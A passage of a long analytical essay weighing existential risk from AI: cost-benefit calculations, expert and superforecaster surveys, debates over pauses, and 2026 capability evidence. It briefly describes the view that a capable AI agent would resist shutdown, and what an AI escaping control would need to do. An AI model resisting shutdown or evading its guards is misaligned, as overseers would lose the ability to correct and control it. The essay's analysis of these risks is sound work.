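3. People who face a new danger, with no past cases to learn from, should listen to those who know the subject best.
4. Many leading AI scientists warn that AI could end humanity, and the chances they give are far from tiny.
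5. The loss would be everyone alive.

He concludes that people should take the danger seriously unless somebody can show that it is extremely unlikely.

The second premise concerns two possible errors, a *false alarm* (acting against a danger that wasn't there) and a *missed alarm* (failing to act against a real one). Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people with chest pain as possible heart attack patients, although most turn out to be fine, because sending home one real case could be fatal. A criminal court does the opposite and lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

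Price was replying to a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. He argues that the editors couldn't possibly have been sure enough to dismiss the risk, since even a real expert who is 99% sure there is no danger leaves a 1% chance that there is. He takes no position on how likely the catastrophe is.

His main illustration is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, the company that supplied the rockets, had warned his managers six months earlier that the seals could cause a catastrophe. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and his colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol at first recommended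 a delay. A NASA official said he was appalled by the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

NASA's managers told the official inquiry that they aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per shuttle launch. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the inquiry, reported that the engineers he asked put the risk at about 1 in 100. The engineers' estimate was close to the actual rate, as NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions. If NASA had met its managers' target, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

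Price accepts that the comparison is imperfect. Boisjoly worked on the very part that failed, whereas AI scientists are warning about machines that don't exist yet, and some leading figures in the field disagree with them. More important for policy, NASA had an easy and obvious remedy, which was to wait for warmer weather, but nobody has an equally obvious remedy for the risk from AI.

Price uses the accident rate of commercial flying as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that could kill everyone. There are about 100,000 flights a day, and he assumes three serious accidents a year, which works out to roughly one accident per 10 million flights. Christiano's 15% is 1.5 million times higher. But passengers accept the risk of flying because they want to get somewhere, and Price's limit ignores the benefits people might get from AI. Governments with nuclear weapons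 have also never kept to a limit as low as one in 10 million.

The principle is a convincing reason to investigate the danger, since investigating takes few resources even if the danger turns out to be a false alarm, but a weaker reason to stop AI development, because stopping could also be a very harmful mistake.

### Turning the principle into a sum

To decide whether a particular measure is worthwhile, people also need to know how well it works and what it costs. The usual rule in cost-benefit analysis is to act when

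probability × fraction of the risk removed × loss > cost

The fraction is relative, so a measure that removes a tenth of a 10% risk lowers it to 9%.

Suppose that a worldwide programme of testing, security and research would cost $1 trillion in total, a little under 1% of the world's yearly output. Suppose it would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills all 8 billion people, and that governments value preventing a death at $1 million on average. (American agencies use about $10 million, but most of the world is much poorer.)

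| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected lives saved | Value | Cost per life saved | Worth $1 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 million | $80 trillion | $12,500 | Yes, 80 times over |
| 1% | 8 million | $8 trillion | $125,000 | Yes, 8 times over |
| 0.01% | 80,000 | $80 billion | $12.5 million | No |

The programme breaks even at a risk of 0.125%, or 1 in 800. A person can therefore think humanity will almost certainly be fine and still have good reason to pay for the programme.

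Multiplying any input by ten has the same effect, so the inputs that matter most are the ones people are least sure of. The value of the loss isn't one of them. At $10 million per life, the programme still wouldn't be worthwhile at 0.01%. If AI caused a collapse that killed half of humanity instead of everyone, the benefits would halve, but none of the answers in the last column would change. The difference between collapse and extinction does matter a great deal for how likely the outcome is.

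Probability matters much more, because the estimates that Growiec and Prettner list run from below 0.01% to above 95%. At 0.01%, even a programme that removed all the risk would be worth only $800 billion, whereas at 10%, a programme that removed one eight-hundredth of the risk would pay for itself. But the fraction removed is just as uncertain, and it can be zero or negative, in which case the programme wouldn't be justified however probable the catastrophe was.

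The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, makes a fuller version of this argument using US figures. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

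Jones then assumes that the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%, that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That is roughly five times the share the country spends on defence.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk between 0% and 2% along with the other uncertain inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. Spending nothing is best, for example, if the risk is only 0.1%, or if the spending is a fifth as effective as he first assumed. Nobody has measured how effective it is, so his averages depend on the ranges he chose. The simulations do show that fairly ordinary assumptions can justify heavy spending.

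### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones takes it for granted that somebody will build advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner ask whether anybody should. They imagine a benevolent planner with two options. Without advanced AI, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With it, consumption grows by 30% a year, but there is a chance *p* that the AI kills everyone as soon as it takes over. If W₀ is humanity's total wellbeing without the AI and W₁ is the total with an AI that turns out to be safe, the planner should build it only if

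(1 − p) × W₁ > W₀

Both totals count the future at a discount of 3% a year.

The highest risk the planner should accept depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, θ. If θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich people already are, and the planner should accept a risk of up to 45%. If θ is 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, wellbeing has a ceiling and the highest acceptable risk falls to 0.28%. If θ is 2, it falls to about 1 in 87,000.

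The 0.28% limit is less reliable than it looks because it depends on the assumed level of current consumption. The paper's results match a starting level about 47,000 times what people need to survive. At that level, people already have more than 99% of the wellbeing that any amount of wealth could bring, so AI could add almost nothing. If current consumption is instead 47 times subsistence, the same formula gives a limit of about 9%. That is still below Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, so anyone who accepts both his estimate and a θ of 1.5 should oppose building superintelligence for now.

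People who agree on the size of the risk can therefore disagree about whether to take it. If both believed the risk was 20%, an executive with a θ of 1 would go ahead, while a voter with a θ of 1.5 would strongly object. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the leaders who will make the decision are unusually willing to take risks.

Even the planner who would accept a 45% risk would much rather pay to remove it, and would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to eliminate a 10% risk. That is less extreme than it sounds, because an economy growing by 30% a year would make up for this eightfold cut in about eight years.

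### Tiny chances of enormous losses

A rule that multiplies probabilities by losses can go badly wrong. Suppose an unarmed stranger demands a wallet and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if he doesn't get it. The victim thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he means it and can do it. A billionth of a trillion is 1,000 expected deaths, so the rule favours handing over the wallet. If it didn't, the stranger could name a bigger number. Philosophers call this *Pascal's mugging*, after Blaise Pascal's argument for betting that God exists.

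Price calls the objection reasonable in general but replies that it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny. That reply is only as reliable as the experts' estimates. A better reply is that the calculation above counts at most 8 billion lives, so nobody can win the argument by claiming that more lives are at stake. If the risk were one in a million, the $1 trillion programme would save 800 lives in expectation, too few to justify it under the rule.

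The objection is stronger against calculations that include future generations, because these can make almost any sacrifice today seem worthwhile. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that if 10¹⁶ more people could live on Earth over the next billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one-millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives.

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that sums like this give hugely exaggerated results. One mistake is to treat the risk over the whole billion years as something that people today can change. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to fall to about two in a million. Many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. A seemingly tiny reduction in the total risk would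 therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk per century, most of which later generations would have to make.

Another mistake is to ignore other dangers. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, it can expect to survive only about four more centuries, so preventing one catastrophe saves far fewer future lives than Bostrom's sum implies. When Thorstad applied this to a published estimate for protection against engineered pandemics, the cost of saving a year of life rose, in one version, from at most $5 to at least $50. The more dangerous people think the world is, the less they should expect to gain in the long run from removing any one danger. The third mistake is to assume that the population will stay as large as the planet can support.

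These criticisms seriously weaken arguments based on the distant future, but they hardly affect a calculation that counts only people alive now. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without special concern for future generations. Jones gives future generations no weight in his main calculation.

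### The risks of precaution and the cost of waiting

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a different objection in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. He criticised the *precautionary principle*, which in its strong form tells people to avoid anything that might cause serious harm until someone proves it safe. Sunstein pointed out that precautions can cause serious harm too, so the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. People overlook this because they consider only one of the risks. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, for instance, Germany shut down nuclear reactors and burned more coal. In 2019 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that this was killing about 1,100 people a year, mostly through air pollution.

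A pause in AI development could also backfire, and Bostrom (2026) lists many ways in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The work might move to less careful countries. Governments might exempt their armed forces, so the most advanced AI would be military. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI might leap forward dangerously when the pause ended. And if people paused too early and nothing happened, they might refuse to pause later, when it would do more good.

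Sunstein's objection defeats a principle that counts only the risk a measure removes. The expected-loss rule can also count any risk the measure adds, by subtracting it when calculating the fraction of risk removed. Sunstein later defended special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as people also consider the costs and the new risks. His objection is a good reason to check each measure for side effects, and compulsory testing of the most powerful models probably has fewer than a worldwide ban.

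Delaying AI could also lead to deaths that it would have prevented. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom hopes that superintelligence could cure disease and ageing. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would raise that to 1,400 by giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would then increase life expectancy unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97%. At 97%, the average would still be 3% of 1,400 years, or 42 years.

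That result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%. The calculation also leaves out who gets the extra years, so killing 97 of every 100 people and giving the other three 1,400 years each would count as an improvement. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

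Whether to delay superintelligence by a year is a more useful question than whether to launch it today or never build it, because few people face the second choice. If superintelligence would end all deaths at once, about 62 million people, or 0.8% of those alive, would die during a year's delay. The delay would save more lives than were lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. For someone who puts the risk at 15%, a year of safety work would have to remove only about a twentieth of it to make the delay worthwhile, compared with more than three-quarters for someone who puts it at 1%.

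Bostrom also finds a case for some waiting in his more detailed models. For many of the inputs he tries, the best plan is to move quickly until a superintelligent system is nearly ready, then pause for some months or a few years, when researchers can test the system itself.

### Whether any measure would help

The expected-loss rule is least helpful for judging how far a proposed measure would lower the risk, which is also what people know least about. Large stakes don't solve this problem, because they also magnify the effect of mistakes about the measure. If the risk is 10%, a measure that cuts it by a thousandth saves 800,000 lives in expectation, but one that raises it by the same amount causes as many deaths. Nobody can predict the effects of an AI treaty that precisely.

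Research is the easiest measure to defend, because it costs relatively little and could show which other measures work. If the risk is 1%, a $10 billion programme would break even by removing one part in 8,000 of it. If the risk is 0.01%, the programme would have to remove one part in 80, which is still not far-fetched. Research could backfire if companies used the results to build more powerful systems sooner, but some of the money can go to work that is hard to misuse in this way, such as better tests. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that only about 400 people worldwide were working on AI alignment in 2022. The number has surely grown, but spending on such work is still close to zero as a share of the world economy.

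Someone who puts the risk at about 1% can therefore reasonably be concerned, want research and outside testing, and accept some cost to get them. Many of the Americans who tell pollsters they are "concerned" about extinction may mean no more than this. Their concern could be proportionate even if they agree with the sceptics that AI probably won't kill everyone. But if the true risk is one in a million, even the $1 trillion programme would be an overreaction.

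A ban or a long pause is much harder to justify this way. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that would stop the development of advanced AI and research into better algorithms everywhere. Given their near-certainty of doom, almost any delay that worked would be justified, but they would still have to show that countries would obey. Bostrom compares three kinds of pause. The leading company could pause to take extra precautions, and this pause would end naturally when a rival caught up, but the company's lead may be only a few months. A national moratorium could last longer, but it might drive the work abroad or into the armed forces. A worldwide ban might prevent that, but it would need strict enforcement, and a government strong enough to enforce it might become dangerous itself or never lift the ban.

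Choosing between responses to the risk requires judgements about rivals, enforcement and timing, which a high p(doom) does not provide. Christiano shares Yudkowsky and Soares's fear of losing control of AI, but they want to outlaw the work, while he has joined the safety committee of a company doing it.

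## What experts and forecasters estimate, and how reliable their estimates are

Most people can't work out the chance of an AI catastrophe, so they rely on a figure from someone who seems to know, as Dana did with Hubinger's 10%. That figure depends heavily on whom they ask. In 2023 the typical AI researcher put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 5%. A year earlier, the typical forecaster in a group with excellent records at predicting world events put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century at 0.38%.

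### Surveys of AI researchers

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. But they may want this because of concerns about jobs or misuse, so the result doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four surveys of researchers' forecasts, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. More than 1,000 researchers took part in the latest, in December 2024, and they badly underestimated how fast AI would advance in mathematics. The 5% that journalists usually quote comes from the 2023 survey.

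For that survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues contacted people who had recently published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Most received one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | People | Median | Mean |
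|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Headlines turned the first answer into a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. That is a misreading, because the question was about existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment that people could survive. The researchers' estimates for extinction alone would presumably have been lower.

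The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean but not the median. Five researchers who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% would have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, the same as the 1,321 researchers. The median better describes a typical researcher. The mean suits someone who thinks every researcher is equally likely to be right and wants to take all their views into account, but it also gives a lot of influence to careless answers and to people who say 50% when they have no idea.

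The answers were also inconsistent. The figure for losing control of AI was higher than the figure for AI advances in general, by more than chance would usually produce. It should have been no higher, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause such an outcome. YouGov's respondents made the same mistake about nuclear weapons in 2023.

Wording can have a far larger effect than this. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked the question. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so they might be harder to sway. But none of them saw such examples, so nobody knows how far their 5% would have fallen.

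Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, which is fairly normal for a survey this large. Those who were worried about AI may have been more likely to respond, although Grace's team kept the invitation vague about the subject to reduce this bias. The bias can't explain the whole result, because the mean on the first question would still have been about 2.4% if everyone who didn't reply had put the risk at zero.

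The same researchers were mostly optimistic. About 68% thought that machines able to do every task better than people were more likely to have good results than bad. 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, yet 58% gave an outcome as bad as extinction at least a 5% chance. Since those last two shares add up to more than 100%, some researchers must have held both views.

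### A tournament meant to change minds

Knowing how AI works doesn't make someone good at forecasting, so in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought specialists together with *superforecasters*, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting competitions. The economist Ezra Karger and colleagues reported the results in 2023.

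The 169 participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of specialists or only of superforecasters, moved to mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers paid prizes for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy, and defined the outcomes much more exactly than most surveys do. A *catastrophe* meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and *extinction* meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

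| Caused by AI, by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

After months of argument, the specialists' estimate of the chance of extinction was still about eight times the superforecasters'. But both groups thought AI was several times more likely to cause a catastrophe, in which a tenth of humanity (roughly 800 million people) dies within five years, than to leave almost nobody alive. Those deaths might or might not bring down the institutions that keep everyone else alive, so the catastrophe figures are only a rough guide to the chance of collapse.

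The specialists were not a random sample of their field. About four in ten of them, compared with about one in ten superforecasters, had been to a meeting of effective altruists, whose movement has long treated AI as a leading danger to humanity. The superforecasters may have been biased too, because they earned their reputations on questions about the next year or two, for which "not much will change" is usually a good answer.

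A smaller project in 2023 looked more closely at why the groups disagreed. The institute paid 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical to spend about eight weeks reading and debating. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. But when the organisers asked about a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group's median was about 40% and the sceptics' was about 30%. The sceptics apparently gave low estimates for 2100 because they expected the world to change slowly, not because they thought AI was safe.

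### Estimates of smaller disasters

Forecasters think smaller disasters are much more likely. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its panel of experts and superforecasters to estimate the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median estimate of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters.

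Here the superforecasters were the more worried group, though in the tournament they had been far less worried than the specialists. The two panels had different members and were four years apart, but the reversal suggests that superforecasters aren't simply complacent about AI. They seem to doubt that a serious accident or attack would escalate to human extinction.

Late in 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a Delphi study for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a Delphi study, experts give estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise. Over three rounds, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. *Catastrophic* meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or harm of similar scale to something like democracy. If governments and companies took no further precautions,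 the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons.

Those figures sound more alarming than anything in the tournament, but much of the difference comes from the definition. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 and Covid-19 killed many millions of people, yet civilisation survived both. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equally severe, and that experts may have had the financial one in mind because it was easiest to picture.

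The experts also gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even after allowing for practical precautions. The format may partly explain such uniform answers, because people asked to divide 100% among five levels of harm tend to assign some probability to every level. The risks also overlap, so adding the percentages together would count some catastrophes twice. For example, AI that helps terrorists build a biological weapon could fall under two of the risks.

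The study is therefore good evidence that specialists expect serious trouble soon, but poor evidence about extinction or collapse. Someone who read only that experts put the chance of "catastrophic outcomes" by 2030 above 10% could easily end up more frightened than the experts were.

### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in AI. Their answers fell roughly into two camps, and people who held one of a camp's beliefs were more likely to hold its others.

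One camp sees AI as a controllable tool. They think software has no aims of its own, so a system that misbehaves is a broken product that its owner can switch off. People who believe this can easily conclude that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other camp sees advanced AI as an agent with goals. They think nearly every goal is easier to achieve if the agent stays on, so a capable enough agent will resist being switched off, and the off switch will be least reliable when people need it most.

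That may be why debate changes so few minds. A sceptic who concedes that future systems might have goals can still rely on the off switch, and someone who accepts that current models are easy to switch off can still fear later ones. But plenty of people must hold some beliefs from each camp, because Field counted two beliefs as linked at a correlation of 0.25, which is fairly weak. While 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

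The least worried experts were also the least familiar with AI safety research. The agent camp's reasoning about the off switch is an example of what researchers call *instrumental convergence*, and 63% of the experts had never heard the term or knew it only by name. A third said the same of the alignment problem. Many experts who dismiss the danger may therefore never have read the argument for it.

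This doesn't show that reading the argument would convince them. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, and those who find the subject silly after one article don't learn its vocabulary. Similarly, people who know many astrological terms are probably more likely than average to believe in astrology. Grace and colleagues also found higher estimates among researchers who had thought more about AI risk, but again it is unclear which came first. Field's safety researchers knew less than the others about some of the harder ideas in machine learning. There were also very few of them, probably seven, since every average Field reports for them is a multiple of one-seventh. Only 10% of the people Field emailed took part.

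Researchers who have studied the arguments still disagree. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees disagreed about how soon it might happen and whether it would lead to explosive progress. The academics were more doubtful than the company researchers, perhaps because they lack inside knowledge, or because the company researchers joined because they already believed in rapid progress.

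### What a poor record on AI progress shows

Unlike forecasts of extinction, forecasts of AI progress can have a track record. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

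The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Forecasters who so badly underestimated what AI could do may also be underestimating the harm it could cause, but that depends on why they thought the risk was low. A forecast of catastrophe depends on at least two estimates, the chance that very powerful AI arrives and the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Suppose two superforecasters, Ana and Ben, both put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Ana thinks superintelligence has a 95% chance of arriving and, if it does, a 0.4% chance of ending humanity.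 Ben thinks it has a 3.8% chance of arriving and, if it does, a 10% chance of ending humanity. If the results in mathematics convince both that superintelligence is certain to arrive, Ana's estimate rises only to 0.4%, while Ben's rises to 10%.

The superforecasters in the tournament seem to have been more like Ana. Their median chance of AI with roughly human abilities arriving by 2100 was about 75%. Making that a certainty would raise their 0.38% estimate only to about 0.5%, if nothing else changed. An earlier arrival might well raise it further, because people would have less time to learn how to control AI. So fast progress is a reason for such forecasters to raise their estimates, but it doesn't determine by how much.

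AI researchers had a similar opportunity to revise their estimates of the risk. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but their median estimate for the chance of extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5%. Either they thought the date had little to do with the danger, or they hadn't connected the two answers.

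In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-range forecasts. The median superforecaster had expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the median specialist in 2030, but it happened in July 2025. Across all the short-range questions, however, the most accurate participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of extinction than the rest. Forecasters with good records also disagree with each other. In 2022 Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with an outstanding record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, about 65 times the estimate for extinction that the superforecasters gave that year. A takeover might leave people alive, but that difference probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

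Forecasters were also better at predicting AI's effects than its abilities. Todd notes that most of them rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A catastrophe would be an effect, so this record gives a little support to people who expect a long delay between invention and consequences. The support is weak because "no large change in 18 months" is an easy forecast to get right.

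The record weakens one common reason for calm, that powerful AI is too far off to matter. It also makes insiders somewhat more credible on the pace of progress, since company leaders have seen models that nobody outside has used and decide how much to spend on the next ones. But this doesn't give them a similar advantage in predicting whether humanity will survive the result.

### Forecasts that cost nothing to get wrong

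Betting markets don't help estimate the chance of human extinction. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out should cost almost nothing whatever people believe, because nobody would be alive to collect. For the same reason, nobody can lose a bet by putting the chance too low.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan found a partial solution. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in advance, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky received the money about 13 years before any repayment was due, so the deal isn't equivalent to an ordinary bet at even odds. If he could earn 5% a year above inflation, the $100 would grow to about $189, and he would expect to break even if he thought the chance of doom was only 6%. We can therefore infer very little from the terms about how pessimistic he is.

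Vague wording also makes forecasts hard to prove wrong. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists some of the estimates that followed Coxon's post. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no date, so there is no deadline for checking his estimate. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so his estimate would no longer apply once a government passed a serious law. Neither can be compared directly with Hubinger's 10% over a decade.

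Narayanan and Kapoor think such numbers shouldn't guide policy. In a July 2024 newsletter essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argued that a trustworthy probability needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory. Astronomers have both for asteroids, but nobody has either for extinction by AI. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and giving it as a precise figure makes it look more exact than it is.

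They also argued that success on ordinary questions wouldn't show whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. Suppose an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance and a forecaster says 1%. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so each time the event fails to occur, the forecaster loses 0.0001 points out of a possible 1, too little to notice. About 300 such events would have to fail to occur before an observer could be fairly sure that 1% was too high.

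This is a serious objection to treating 3% or 10% as a measurement. It applies equally to 0.01%, because a forecaster who underestimates the risk of disasters also has an excellent record until one happens. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer policies that make sense whatever the probability.

Some policies can be compared without a reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how to divide computing power between safety research and other work. It starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe, taken from the AI Futures Project, and also tries Samotsvety's 25%. Changing the figure changes the level of danger in the model but not how the policies compare, provided that a pause removes the same proportion of the danger. The probability still matters a great deal when deciding how much to spend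 in total, as the calculations about a $1 trillion programme showed.

AI might one day provide a less partisan estimate. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is still unclear how quickly that skill fades on other kinds of question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an early attempt in which researchers put the 2023 survey's general question to language models, word for word. The models gave a figure of about 10%, twice the human median. They were trained on human writing that includes many arguments about p(doom), so their answer may be little more than an average of what people have already written.

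### Whether the public is more alarmed than the experts

The researchers' 5% is a probability, so it can't be compared directly with the share of Americans (45%) who told YouGov in April 2026 that they were concerned about AI ending humanity. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% could truthfully say they were very concerned, but not that extinction was *likely*. The 27% of voters who called it likely in The Argument's poll were therefore much more pessimistic than the typical researcher of 2023, and the gap between them and the typical superforecaster was even wider.

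In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked American adults and about 1,000 AI experts in the United States the same question about how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Among the public, 51% were more concerned than excited, compared with 15% of the experts. The public is therefore more worried than experts about AI in general, but this doesn't show that it is also more worried about extinction, because the two attitudes don't always go together. Many people who fear for humanity, for example, use chatbots every day.

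Kestin and Soares adapted their question from the researchers' survey, and their Harvard audience's median was about 50%, compared with the researchers' 5%. But people who choose to attend a talk on extinction are very unrepresentative of the public.

Other pairs of questions are less similar than they look. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll. In 2023, only 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. But the researchers had to imagine every AI project in the world changing speed together for five years, which differs from judging whether AI is moving too fast now. Three years of rapid progress also separate the answers, and the survey that Sandle reports suggests researchers may have since moved closer to the public.

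Like the public, most researchers worry more about other effects of AI than about catastrophe. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which over 4,000 researchers said in their own words what worried them most about AI. The team had heard that many computer scientists were fixated on existential threats but found "a very different story". The title goes further and suggests that researchers aren't concerned about such threats, which doesn't follow from the survey. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% may still name disinformation first because it is already happening.

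The clearest matched comparison is about what AI will be able to do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) compares how US adults and Anthropic staff answered the same questions. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

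In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The public and the staff seem to reason similarly from AI's abilities to its effect on jobs, but they have very different expectations of those abilities. If the same were true of catastrophe, people outside the industry would grow more afraid as they came to share the insiders' view of AI's abilities. The Harvard audience, who had come to hear about extinction, may be an early example. But most of the superforecasters already expected human-level AI this century and still thought extinction very unlikely, which suggests that fear would not rise in this way.

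## What AI systems have done so far and how far it supports the fear

People can check whether today's AI already does some of the things a catastrophe would require, even though they can't measure the accuracy of an extinction forecast. An AI that escaped control would have to outdo the people guarding it, do harm that nobody had asked for, gain access to important systems and get past their defences. Events in 2026 provide evidence on each point, but most could plausibly be either an early sign of worse to come or a contained fault that people caught and can fix.

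### How much AI can do

AI's most impressive results are in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which computer scientists had failed to settle for over twenty years (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). Proving theorems wouldn't help an AI much in shutting down a power grid, but the same skills are useful in AI research, and an AI that speeds up its own development could become far more capable than the people guarding it.

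In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding needed to run finished models. The Rundown AI adds that people had to step in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and that OpenAI's success charts leave out uncertain outcomes.

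Tests by outsiders show weaker results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and no model met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. This fits Narayanan's point that AI does best where someone can check the answer, since no computer can reliably check whether a researcher has noticed what matters.

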